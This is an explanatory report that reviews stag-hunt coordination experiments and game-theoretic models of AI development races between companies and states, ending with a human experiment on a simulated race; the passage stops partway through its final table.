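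In 2003, Schmidt, Shupp, Walker and Ostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Cooper and colleagues. Their 160 players each played one of four games for eight rounds, and the share choosing restraint rose from 61 to 66 per cent. The team reported that players chose the payoff-dominant action "more often than not", as Harsanyi and Selten had originally proposed. In two of the games, however, the threshold was 50 per cent, so neither equilibrium was risk dominant. At that threshold, about 90 per cent of players chose restraint by the eighth round (a figure that includes one of Straub's groups). In one of the two games with a threshold of 75 per cent, only 20 per cent did. The two teams tested different thresholds, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

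### What a wrong choice costs

Two games can have the same threshold but differ in how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. If a player thinks its rival will restrain with probability q, the expected payoff from restraint minus the expected payoff from racing is

[(R − T) + (P − S)] × (q − q*).

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck called the sum in square brackets the *optimization premium*. In the running example it is 6, so a player that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to restrain loses only 0.4 on average by restraining. If the premium were 60, the same player would lose 4.

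In 2001 they compared three games with the same 80 per cent threshold but different premiums. The table gives the payoffs, scaled so that R is 45 and S is 0.

| T | P | Optimization premium | Expected loss from restraint at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 42 | 12 | 15 | 4.5 |

Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds. In the first round, 53 per cent of players chose restraint in the game with the largest premium and 70 per cent in the one with the middle premium. By the eighth round, those figures had fallen to 31 and 55 per cent. Across all three games, restraint fell from 63 per cent in the first round to 24 per cent in the last. Groups playing the same game also diverged. In the eighth round of the middle game, restraint ranged from 13 per cent in one group to 88 per cent in another.

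People seem to give up restraint sooner when they lose more by it, even if the threshold is the same. But players in the game with the largest premium also had less to gain from joint restraint over joint racing, since R exceeds P by only 5 in that game, compared with 25 and 33 in the other two. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

### Eight experiments together

Dal Bó and colleagues combined data from eight experiments, including those by Cooper, Straub, Schmidt, Battalio and their colleagues. The data cover 970 people and 18 sets of payoffs. Players could not send messages in any of the games, and no two players stayed paired throughout.

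The original payoffs were on very different scales, so they divided each payoff difference by R − P, the amount by which joint restraint is better than joint racing. This leaves two numbers:

- Λ = (R − T) / (R − P), the gain from matching restraint
- λ = (P − S) / (R − P), the lone-restraint loss

In the running example, Λ is 0.33 and λ is 0.67. Restraint's basin of attraction, 1 − q*, is Λ / (Λ + λ), or one third.

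Restraint was more common when Λ was larger and less common when λ was larger. Both effects more than doubled between the first round and the eighth, so people responded more to the payoffs as they gained experience. Restraint also rose with the size of its basin, and this relationship grew stronger with experience too.

Joint restraint was risk dominant for only two sets of payoffs, and by the eighth round at least 96 per cent of players chose restraint with each. Where restraint's basin of attraction was between 0.1 and 0.5, so that racing was risk dominant, the share of players choosing restraint in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and in several groups everyone chose it.

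Results differed widely even among games with the same threshold. The games in the next table all have a threshold of 80 per cent. Some come from a 2012 experiment by Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen, who repeated one of Battalio and colleagues' games and added two more.

| Lone-restraint loss, as a multiple of R − P | Experiments | Restraint in round 1 | Restraint in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Battalio; Dubois | 75% | 71% |
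| 0.8 | Battalio | 70% | 55% |
| 1.5 | Dubois | 72% | 55% |
| 4 | Cooper; Clark; Straub | 41% | 13% |
| 8 | Battalio | 53% | 31% |

Restraint tended to last longer when the loss from restraining alone was small compared with the gain from joint restraint. The fourth row is lower than the fifth, possibly because of how often the same players met. In Battalio and colleagues' groups of eight, any two players could expect to meet about 11 times in 75 rounds. Cooper and colleagues' players met each opponent twice, and Clark and Straub's never met the same opponent again. Dal Bó and colleagues found that at this threshold, restraint was more common in experiments where the same players could expect to meet more often. That is a reason to expect more restraint from a few AI companies that deal with one another for years than from students who meet once.

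The combined data provide little evidence about what happens when restraint becomes fairly safe, because 72 per cent of the payoff sets have a basin between one fifth and one third.

### Sixteen games at once

Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 students at Brown University play 16 stag hunts at once on one screen. R was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S each took four values. The students played for 15 rounds, with a new opponent each round. At the end, the computer picked one game from one round, and the students received $35 per 100 points they had earned in it.

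The table shows the share of players who chose restraint in the last round, with the belief threshold in brackets.

| | S = 10 | S = 20 | S = 30 | S = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 9% (91%) | 11% (89%) | 21% (86%) | 50% (80%) |
| **T = 65** | 10% (67%) | 20% (62%) | 36% (55%) | 84% (44%) |
| **T = 45** | 19% (53%) | 40% (47%) | 80% (40%) | 96% (31%) |
| **T = 25** | 57% (43%) | 91% (38%) | 96% (32%) | 97% (24%) |

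Joint restraint is risk dominant in the eight games with a threshold below 50 per cent. On average, 80 per cent of players chose restraint in those games and 22 per cent in the other eight. But risk dominance did not guarantee that most players chose restraint. With T at 45 and S at 20, joint restraint is risk dominant, but only 40 per cent chose it, fewer than in the game with T at 85 and S at 40, where it is not risk dominant. With T at 25 and S at 10, one group ended above 90 per cent restraint and another below 20 per cent. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports that only half the players in a different coordination game chose the action that both payoff dominance and risk dominance favour.

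From these results and the older experiments, Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose restraint. The size of restraint's basin of attraction was a better guide to how many would. In the 16 games, the basin's size mattered mainly when restraint was risk dominant, and changes in it made little difference when the threshold was above 50 per cent, where restraint was not risk dominant.

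Because T and S varied separately, the experiment also shows which mattered more. Averaged over the four values of T, raising S from 10 to 40 increased restraint in the last round from 24 to 82 per cent. Averaged over the four values of S, lowering T from 85 to 25 increased it from 23 to 85 per cent. The effects are about the same size, but S changed by only 30 points and T by 60, so each point added to S increased restraint nearly twice as much as each point taken from T.

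The threshold alone would not predict this, because the change in S lowered the average threshold from 63 to 45 per cent, while the change in T lowered it from 86 to 34. These players may have focused especially on the worst possible result of restraint. But the finding may not be general. In the older experiments, whose payoffs and procedures differed in many ways, a change in Λ had a larger effect than an equal change in λ.

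Playing 16 games at once also changed behaviour. Another 134 people played only one game each, with either T = 45 and S = 30 or T = 65 and S = 20. In both games, restraint was much more common than when the same game was one of 16. Racing is risk dominant in the second game, and only 20 per cent of players ended up choosing restraint when it was one of 16. When it was the only game they played, restraint increased with experience and reached a high level.

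One possible reason is that 16 games are harder to think about than one. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues made the single games more complicated by giving players five actions instead of two, but people behaved much as they had with two. A better-supported explanation is that people carried over their behaviour from one game to another. In the first round, players were more likely to choose restraint in a game if the games next to it on the screen had large basins of restraint, though this effect was no longer statistically clear in the last round.

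This makes it hard to predict behaviour from the threshold alone. The running example has a threshold of two thirds. So do Straub's game, where nine out of ten players chose restraint, and the game above with T = 65 and S = 10, where one out of ten did.

### Is it just risk aversion?

Another 70 people played the same 16 games for chances to win a fixed prize, and their choices provide most of the evidence that risk aversion is not the main obstacle. Each point gave a player a 1 per cent chance of winning $35, so joint racing brought a 60 per cent chance of $35 instead of a certain $21.

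If risk aversion had been keeping people from choosing restraint, more of them should have chosen it under this lottery. But Dal Bó and colleagues found that the two groups differed significantly in only 3 of the 16 games in the first round and in none in the last. Three of the eight older experiments had also paid in lottery tickets, with no consistent effect. The test depends on people treating probabilities as the theory assumes, and their published abstract calls the lottery method "an attempt to induce risk neutral preferences". The prize was also $35, and people who are relaxed about losing that much may be far more cautious about losing a company.

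### What a higher joint payoff does

R was the same in all 16 games, so they cannot show whether people choose restraint more often when the reward for joint restraint is larger. Raising R alone would also lower the threshold. To test the effect of the reward's size separately, an experimenter has to raise R while keeping R − T and P − S fixed.

In two of the games in Silva's collection, R − T is 11 and P − S is 13, so both games have a threshold of 54 per cent and an optimization premium of 24. But joint restraint pays only 1 point more than joint racing in the first game, and about 71 points more in the second. In theory, this difference should not affect a player's choice.

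It still affected choices. In the first round, 64 per cent of players chose restraint in the first game and 81 per cent in the second. By round 75 the shares were 50 and 88 per cent. Each game had only four groups, and the 50 per cent is an average of very different outcomes. In one group everyone chose restraint, in another almost everyone raced, and the other two split about evenly.

Silva suggests that players use the difference between R and P to coordinate. A large difference gives each player a reason to expect restraint from the other, so it may raise q even though it leaves q* unchanged. In an experiment reported in *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) separated the effects of payoff dominance and risk dominance from those of feedback, repetition and complexity, and found that each of the two criteria influenced choices independently.

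Silva's own measure, *relative salience*, combines the two. After rescaling the payoffs so that R is 1 and S is 0, and writing p and t for the rescaled values of P and T, it is

σ = [e / (e + eᵖ)] ÷ [eᵖ / (eᵖ + e¹⁻ᵗ)].

The first bracket compares R with P and represents the attraction of restraint. The second compares the lone-restraint loss with the gain from matching restraint and represents the attraction of racing. In Silva's data, average restraint stayed above 50 per cent only when σ was above about 1.15. The running example has p = 0.4 and t = 0.8, so its σ of 1.17 is close to this boundary. If R and T both rose by 10, to 20 and 18, the threshold would still be two thirds but σ would rise to 1.31.

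Silva found that σ predicted choices better than basin size did. But the comparison left out games in which restraint is risk dominant, which are where basin size mattered most in the experiments at Brown. Silva had also used the same data to compare several versions of the formula, so new experiments would be a fairer test.

### When players can raise R themselves

In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) let 606 Purdue University students increase the joint payoff. Pairs stayed together for three rounds. In each round, both players first decided whether to invest 15 points, then chose between a "team task", which corresponds to restraint, and an "individual task", which corresponds to racing.

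R began at 87, T and P were both 73, and S was 17, which gives a threshold of 80 per cent, as in Cooper and colleagues' game. Each investment raised R for both players by b points for the rest of the match and left the other payoffs unchanged. The computer picked b for each pair from the even numbers between 2 and 20. If both players invested once, the threshold would fall to 76 per cent when b was 2 and to 51 per cent when b was 20.

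An investment brings a return only if both players choose the team task afterwards, and the partner gets half of the benefit. Suppose b is 10. In the last round, an investment costs 15 points and brings each player 10, so the pair gains but the investor loses. An investment in the first round brings each player 10 points in each of three rounds, or 30 in all. A player should therefore invest in the first round if they think the pair is at least 50 per cent likely to choose the team task in every round (assuming for simplicity that the pair otherwise never chooses it).

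Players invested 65 per cent of the time. They responded strongly to the incentive b, and each extra point of it raised the investment rate by about 4 percentage points. They chose the team task 86 per cent of the time, and slightly more often when b was higher.

Over the three rounds, 75 per cent of pairs always chose the team task together. Of all pairs, 43 per cent achieved the best possible result, while 32 per cent always chose the team task but made the wrong investments, usually too few. In the remaining 25 per cent, at least one player chose the individual task at some point. If players have to fund a rise in R themselves, it may therefore come too slowly, because each ignores the benefit to the other.

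In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, which had the same starting threshold, restraint almost vanished. The higher R cannot fully explain the difference, because players chose the team task only slightly more often when b was higher. Meeting the same partner three times and seeing the word "team" may also have encouraged them to cooperate. Investing also helped by making the other player about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the team task in that round. Gill and colleagues think this is because investing suggests that a player intends to cooperate, since the investment would otherwise be wasted.

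Before the main experiment, the students had played seven ordinary stag hunts without learning the results. Those who chose restraint more often in those games, especially when it was less risky, later invested more. So did those who were better at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

### Students and small stakes

Most players in these experiments began by choosing restraint. At least half of the players chose it in the first round in 77 per cent of the sessions that Silva examined. By the final round, at least half were racing in 71 per cent of sessions, and at least four fifths still chose restraint in 18 per cent.

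The stakes were far smaller than in an AI race. At Brown, a player who restrained alone lost at most $17.50 compared with racing, and only if the computer picked that game for payment. No experiment has tested a loss that could bankrupt a company or leave a country defenceless. Multiplying every payoff by a million would leave the threshold the same but make the loss from a wrong choice a million times as large. If people responded as Battalio and colleagues' players did, those who doubt their rivals would abandon restraint even sooner. But large stakes may lead people to think harder or to look for ways to make restraint safer, an option the players in these experiments did not have.

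Unlike AI developers, the students also knew every payoff exactly, and both players saw the same numbers. They decided alone and for themselves, while the head of a company or government answers to investors, colleagues or voters, who may judge a failed attempt at restraint more harshly than joining a race that everyone else was running.

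## When do formal models of AI races make racing the safer choice?

Researchers who model AI races have to assume the payoffs, and they disagree about which game results. Some start from a prisoner's dilemma, while others argue that the shared danger makes the race a stag hunt. Even in a stag hunt, racing may be the safer choice, because joint restraint can be an equilibrium without being risk dominant.

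### The dispute over the game

Root's 2026 paper for the US research organisation RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. The final version adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intend, and these could create conditions for cooperation. The case for a prisoner's dilemma is therefore strongest when the model leaves out these shared dangers.

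In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) lists five conditions for a coordination failure and argues that AI development meets them all. One condition is that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever others do, which rules out a stag hunt. Dasdan's evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But drones do not threaten the side that builds them the way uncontrolled AI might, so the drone war is weak evidence about whether T exceeds R in an AI race.

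*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* with the argument that the AI race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. On this view, racing raises the risk of both a great-power war and a loss of control over AI, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar case in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then revise two of them.

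| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Joint racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

P, the payoff when both sides race, falls because hurried development leaves less time for safety research and makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a preventive war. T, the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, falls because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, who could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

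Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still never worse than restraint. Both actions have a payoff of 3 against a restrained rival, while racing has a payoff 1 higher than restraint against a racing rival. The belief threshold is therefore 100 per cent, so any doubt about the rival's restraint favours racing.

They ask readers to look at the order of the payoffs and not at the exact numbers, but the order depends on which outcomes include a penalty for danger. They subtracted 1 for danger only when both countries race. A lone racer can also lose control of its AI, and the resulting catastrophe would reach the country that held back. Subtracting 1 from T and S as well gives R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = −1, which is a stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, the same as in the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0).

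Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race, and they take no stand on whether a country should race if one were. One of their reasons is that a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. The belief threshold leaves out this effect because it treats the rival's choice as independent of the player's. Suppose the rival in the running example would restrain with probability 30 per cent after seeing the player race. Racing then has an expected payoff of 5.2, and restraint is better if the rival would respond to it with restraint more than 52 per cent of the time, rather than the 67 per cent required when the choices are independent. This argument works only if the rival sees the player's choice before making its own.

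### How much danger it takes

A simple model shows how the game changes with the danger. If both players restrain, nobody builds the dangerous system and each gets 0. If one races, it builds the system and loses control of it with probability p, a catastrophe that costs each player D. Otherwise the builder gains W and its rival loses L. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system matters. The payoffs are then:

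- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W − pD
- P = (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD
- S = −(1 − p)L − pD

The expected harm from catastrophe, pD, is the same in T, P and S, so a player that restrains alone gains no safety. It also gives up an even chance of winning, so the lone-restraint loss is (1 − p)(W + L)/2. This loss is always positive, so racing is the best response to racing.

The gain from matching restraint is pD − (1 − p)W. The game is therefore a stag hunt when

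p/(1 − p) > W/D,

and a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is lower (as long as L is at least W). L does not appear in this condition, because a player whose rival restrains is in no danger of losing the race. However terrible defeat would be, fear of it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

It can make racing risk dominant, though, because L is part of the lone-restraint loss. Joint restraint is risk dominant only if

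pD > (1 − p)(3W + L)/2.

Suppose a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W). Joint restraint is then an equilibrium when p is above 10 per cent. It is risk dominant only when p is above about 18 per cent if losing is as bad as winning is good (L = W), or above 40 per cent if losing is as bad as a catastrophe (L = 9W). The next table, calculated from the same payoffs, gives the belief threshold.

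| Probability of catastrophe | Belief threshold if L = W | Belief threshold if L = 9W |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None: racing is always better | None: racing is always better |
| 12% | 81% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Some advocates of racing regard defeat as comparable to a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast reportedly influenced US policy circles, as writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Someone who believes this and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 20 per cent should still prefer joint restraint to every other outcome, but should race unless at least 80 per cent sure that the rival will hold back.

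A worse catastrophe does not always make restraint the safer choice. If D rises while L stays at W, the threshold for p falls towards zero. If L rises with D, because both mean losing everything, joint restraint is risk dominant only when p is above one third, however large the two losses are. Two governments can therefore agree that uncontrolled AI would be a disaster and still find racing safer, if each thinks defeat would be as bad.

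### When racing and pacing are both stable

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the single choice with a model in which two companies can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a rate g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger unless the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. While it is ahead, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as its lead grows. *Pacing*, the model's version of restraint, means advancing at rate g, level with safety research.

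A company that develops at top speed raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the model's actual risks. Their main theorem compares this hazard with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes for companies level with safety |
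|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The cutoffs differ because one comes from a joint decision and the other from a decision made alone. If both companies race instead of pacing, each goes faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that rate, each company does better if both race than if both pace, so they have no reason to coordinate on pacing. A company whose rival races anyway will suffer the damage at rate β whatever it does. Slowing down would therefore reduce its growth by (1 − g)α, and is worthwhile only if the hazard is above that rate.

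The band in which both outcomes are stable therefore has a width of (1 − g)β. It widens as one company's progress does more damage to the other's profits, and it narrows as safety research speeds up.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the band with an effective hazard of 0.9 and α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Two companies that start level with each other and with safety each get 0.40 per unit of initial profits if both pace forever, and 0.345 if both race forever.

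In the next case, one company has a small lead over a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, its payoff is 0.3396. If it races from the start, its payoff is 0.3448, so it races. Slowing down avoids danger for a short time, but the company loses its lead.

The difference is only 1.5 per cent. If the rival had switched to pacing once it caught up, the leader would have gained by slowing down, receiving about 0.370 by the same formulas. The companies in the model have no doubts about each other's strategies, but by these figures a leader that did have doubts should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to respond by pacing.

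That figure depends on the size of the lead, since a larger lead takes longer to give away. If the lead were twice as large, the leader would need to think a favourable response about 48 per cent likely. If it were three times as large, slowing down at once would have a lower payoff than racing even if the rival were certain to respond favourably.

Under the pacing strategy, a leader still races when safety research is far behind AI. In this model, AI that is already beyond the level of safety research remains dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up would mean both lost growth and a long exposure to disaster.

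### How much trust it takes to stop

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company can resume racing if its rival fails to cooperate. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh make stopping permanent. A company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and it can't be sure the rival would ever stop. Each company is either rational or of a type that never stops, which might be an AI developer convinced that there is no danger. *Trust* is the probability that the rival is rational.

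In their main numerical example, profits are worth the following per unit of current profit, if the average delay is two periods:

- 10 if both companies stop at once
- 5.45 if a company's rival stops at once and the company races on until it has confirmation
- 3.24 if a company stops first and a rational rival stops on learning of it
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 if a company stops and its rival never does

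For the decision whether to stop at an agreed moment, R is 10, T is 5.45, P is 1.18 and S is 0.74, so the belief threshold is 0.44/(4.55 + 0.44), or about 9 per cent. Stopping first is harder to justify, because even a rational rival keeps racing for a while. It is worthwhile only if trust is above 0.44/(3.24 − 0.74), or about 17 per cent. The numerator in both fractions is P − S, the loss from stopping while the rival keeps racing.

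These two figures are the boundaries of Fudenberg and Koh's three zones.

| Trust in the rival | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | In every equilibrium, both companies race until disaster |
| 9–17% | Stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and two rational companies are unlikely to race forever |

The theorem shows that if the odds that a rival is rational are k times the odds at the upper boundary, the probability that two rational companies both race forever is at most 1/k². If a rival has a 50 per cent chance of being rational, this limit is about 4 per cent.

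The thresholds of 9 and 17 per cent are low because the modelled technology is extremely dangerous. While either company races, disaster strikes once per period on average, and profits per period grow by at most half that rate. If the disaster rate fell from 1 to 0.7, the same formulas would give thresholds of about 26 and 30 per cent. The thresholds also depend on how quickly companies detect a stop.

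More danger makes stopping more attractive here because the danger ends when both companies stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider risks that persist afterwards, such as those from a system that already exists. A company then compares the growth in its profits with

(increase in the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard).

With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a hazard that rises by 1 percentage point a year, the expression is 10 per cent when the hazard is 5 per cent, and 5 per cent when the hazard is 15 per cent. A company whose profits would grow by 7 per cent a year would therefore stop at the lower hazard and continue at the higher one. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a company that expects disaster anyway has little future profit to protect.

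### A frontrunner and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues model two states competing to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every economically relevant field. One state may be ahead. Each state either races or pauses for maximum safety, and a state that pauses can still win. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins without a catastrophe, 1 − w if it loses without one, and −C if there is a catastrophe, where w is the winner's advantage. The winner causes a catastrophe with probability d if it raced and never if it paused.

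Racing also improves a state's odds of winning. If its rival pauses, the odds are multiplied by eᵇ, where b is d/σ and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Let v be the laggard's chance of winning when both states take the same action. The frontrunner then has two thresholds. It pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C > (w/d)(1 − e⁻ᵇ)v − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

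C > ((1 − d)w/d)(eᵇ − 1)v − 1.

The laggard's thresholds follow the same formulas with 1 − v in place of v, so they are higher. A frontrunner has less to gain from extra speed, because it will probably win anyway.

Roussel and colleagues set d at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. With σ = 0.1 and a winner who takes everything (w = 1), the frontrunner's thresholds are about 5.2v − 1 and 19.7v − 1. The four right-hand columns of the next table correspond to the paper's four "strategic worlds": Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. The figures are values of C calculated from the formulas.

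| Frontrunner's chance of winning at equal effort | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Stag hunt | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6–8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | Never | 2.9–3.9 | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | 1.0–3.7 | Never | Above 3.7 |

In an even race, a joint pause is stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (C = 1.6), but it isn't risk dominant until C reaches 2.9. Between those two values, racing is the safer choice. When σ is doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, extra speed improves a state's odds less. A joint pause is then stable when C is above 0.8 and risk dominant when C is above 1.2, and racing stops being an equilibrium when C reaches 2.2.

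A moderate lead shrinks the range of C in which the game is a stag hunt. The frontrunner becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. When the frontrunner has a 75 per cent chance of winning, the joint pause is risk dominant by the Nash product comparison if C is above about 3.1, which is most of that range. With a large lead, the game is never a stag hunt. For middling values of C, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. Reassuring the laggard would not help in that case, since it already knows the frontrunner will pause.

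Roussel and colleagues do not estimate C. They argue that governments' estimates of it are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but the model requires C to be high relative to the value of winning, and governments may have raised their estimates of both.

### What happens to a player that restrains alone

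The models differ most in what they assume about S, and therefore in whether racing can ever stop being the best response to racing.

| Model | Position of a lone restrainer | Is restraint ever better against a rival that keeps racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs W, L and D | Loses the race or suffers a catastrophe, with no reduction in danger | No |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Gets 0, compared with 1 for joint racing | They leave this open |
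| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Loses ground but can resume racing; a leader also gets a spell without danger | Yes, for a leader, if the hazard is above (1 − g)α |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Stays at its current level for good while the danger continues | No, unless the rival stops on learning of it |
| Roussel and colleagues | Has a smaller chance of winning (18 per cent in an even race), but would win safely | Yes, if C is high enough |

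A player loses least by restraining alone when it can reverse that choice or can still win, and in both cases mutual racing stops being an equilibrium if the danger is high enough. In the model with payoffs W, L and D, where a player who restrains alone gives up the race, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any danger short of certain catastrophe. Greater danger can still make joint restraint risk dominant in that model, but each player then needs some confidence that the other will restrain too.

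In *Racing to Ruin*, greater danger can remove the racing equilibrium even though stopping is permanent, because a rational rival stops once it learns that the other company has stopped. When trust is 20 per cent and the rate of disaster is 0.7, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. If the rate is 1, a company does better by stopping first than by racing forever, so both companies racing with certainty is no longer an equilibrium.

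These models also do little to show whether a racer would be more careful with no rival close behind. In the model with payoffs W, L and D, the probability of catastrophe is the same with one racer as with two. Suppose instead that it is 30 per cent when both race and 15 per cent when only one does, with D still 9W. If L = W, restraining alone now has an expected payoff of −2.2W, compared with −2.7W for joint racing. Each player would restrain whatever the other did, so joint racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

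If losing is as bad as a catastrophe (L = 9W), the same change makes restraint harder. The lone restrainer gets −9W whether or not the rival's system works, so it gains nothing from the rival's extra care. The lone racer is more likely to survive and enjoy its victory, so its payoff T rises from −2W to −0.5W, and the belief threshold goes up from 64 to 88 per cent.

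## How do people and language models behave in simulated AI races?

Formal models of AI races calculate what players should do, but people may act differently. To test this, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each run a company in a technology race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). Another team then had language models play the same race.

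### The rules of the race

In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. They also earn points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so the average length is nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each.

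The one drawback of Unsafe development is that the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Under the 60 per cent cap, a winner who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Players who tie face the same risk, but a player who finishes behind faces none.

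In all, 340 people completed the experiment, and every 100 points earned them £2.

### What people did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices.

Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time under the 60 per cent cap and 56.4 per cent under the 90 per cent cap. To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters had asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These picks did not predict how often players chose Unsafe.

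The experimenters added the group with the 10 per cent cap later, and its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison of averages, but not in a regression that allows for players' backgrounds and the influence of paired players on each other. Among other differences between the groups, South Africans made up 69 per cent of the group with the 10 per cent cap but only 23 per cent of the group with the 60 per cent cap.

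After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted. They used logistic regressions, in which a coefficient of 0.69 means a factor doubles the odds of choosing Unsafe.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round (simpler regression) | 0.863 | 2.4 times as high |
| Rival chose Unsafe last round, player chose Safe (full regression) | 0.607 | 1.8 times as high |
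| Player is one step behind, both chose Safe last round | 0.296 | 1.3 times as high |

The rival's last move had the clearest effect, but its size is uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own typical level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this finding. The effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each player's first move. It also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimate reverses, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

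Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect to a fear of falling behind, but the payoffs may explain it more simply. Unsafe earns 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival does, and a player who finishes behind cannot suffer a setback. A player who cannot catch up therefore earns more by choosing Unsafe.

### Does risk dominance predict these choices?

Suppose each player picks one action and keeps to it for the whole race, so that always choosing Safe is restraint and always choosing Unsafe is racing. Fernández Domingos and Han give the average payoffs for a nine-round race, where c is the cap:

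- R = 59
- T = 121.6 × (1 − c)
- P = 68 × (1 − c)
- S = 5.4

They calculate that joint restraint is an equilibrium when the cap is above about 51.5 per cent, and that joint racing is an equilibrium when the cap is below about 92.1 per cent. Between those values, the race is a stag hunt.

They do not say which equilibrium is risk dominant, but their payoffs are enough to work it out. Joint restraint is risk dominant if R − T exceeds P − S, which means

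59 + 5.4 > (121.6 + 68) × (1 − c),

or a cap above about 66 per cent. (The instructions wrongly told players that a race would last ten rounds on average, but ten rounds give the same figure.) The next table sets the resulting belief thresholds beside what people did.

| Cap | R | T | P | S | Belief threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | None: racing is always better | 64% |
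| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 56% |
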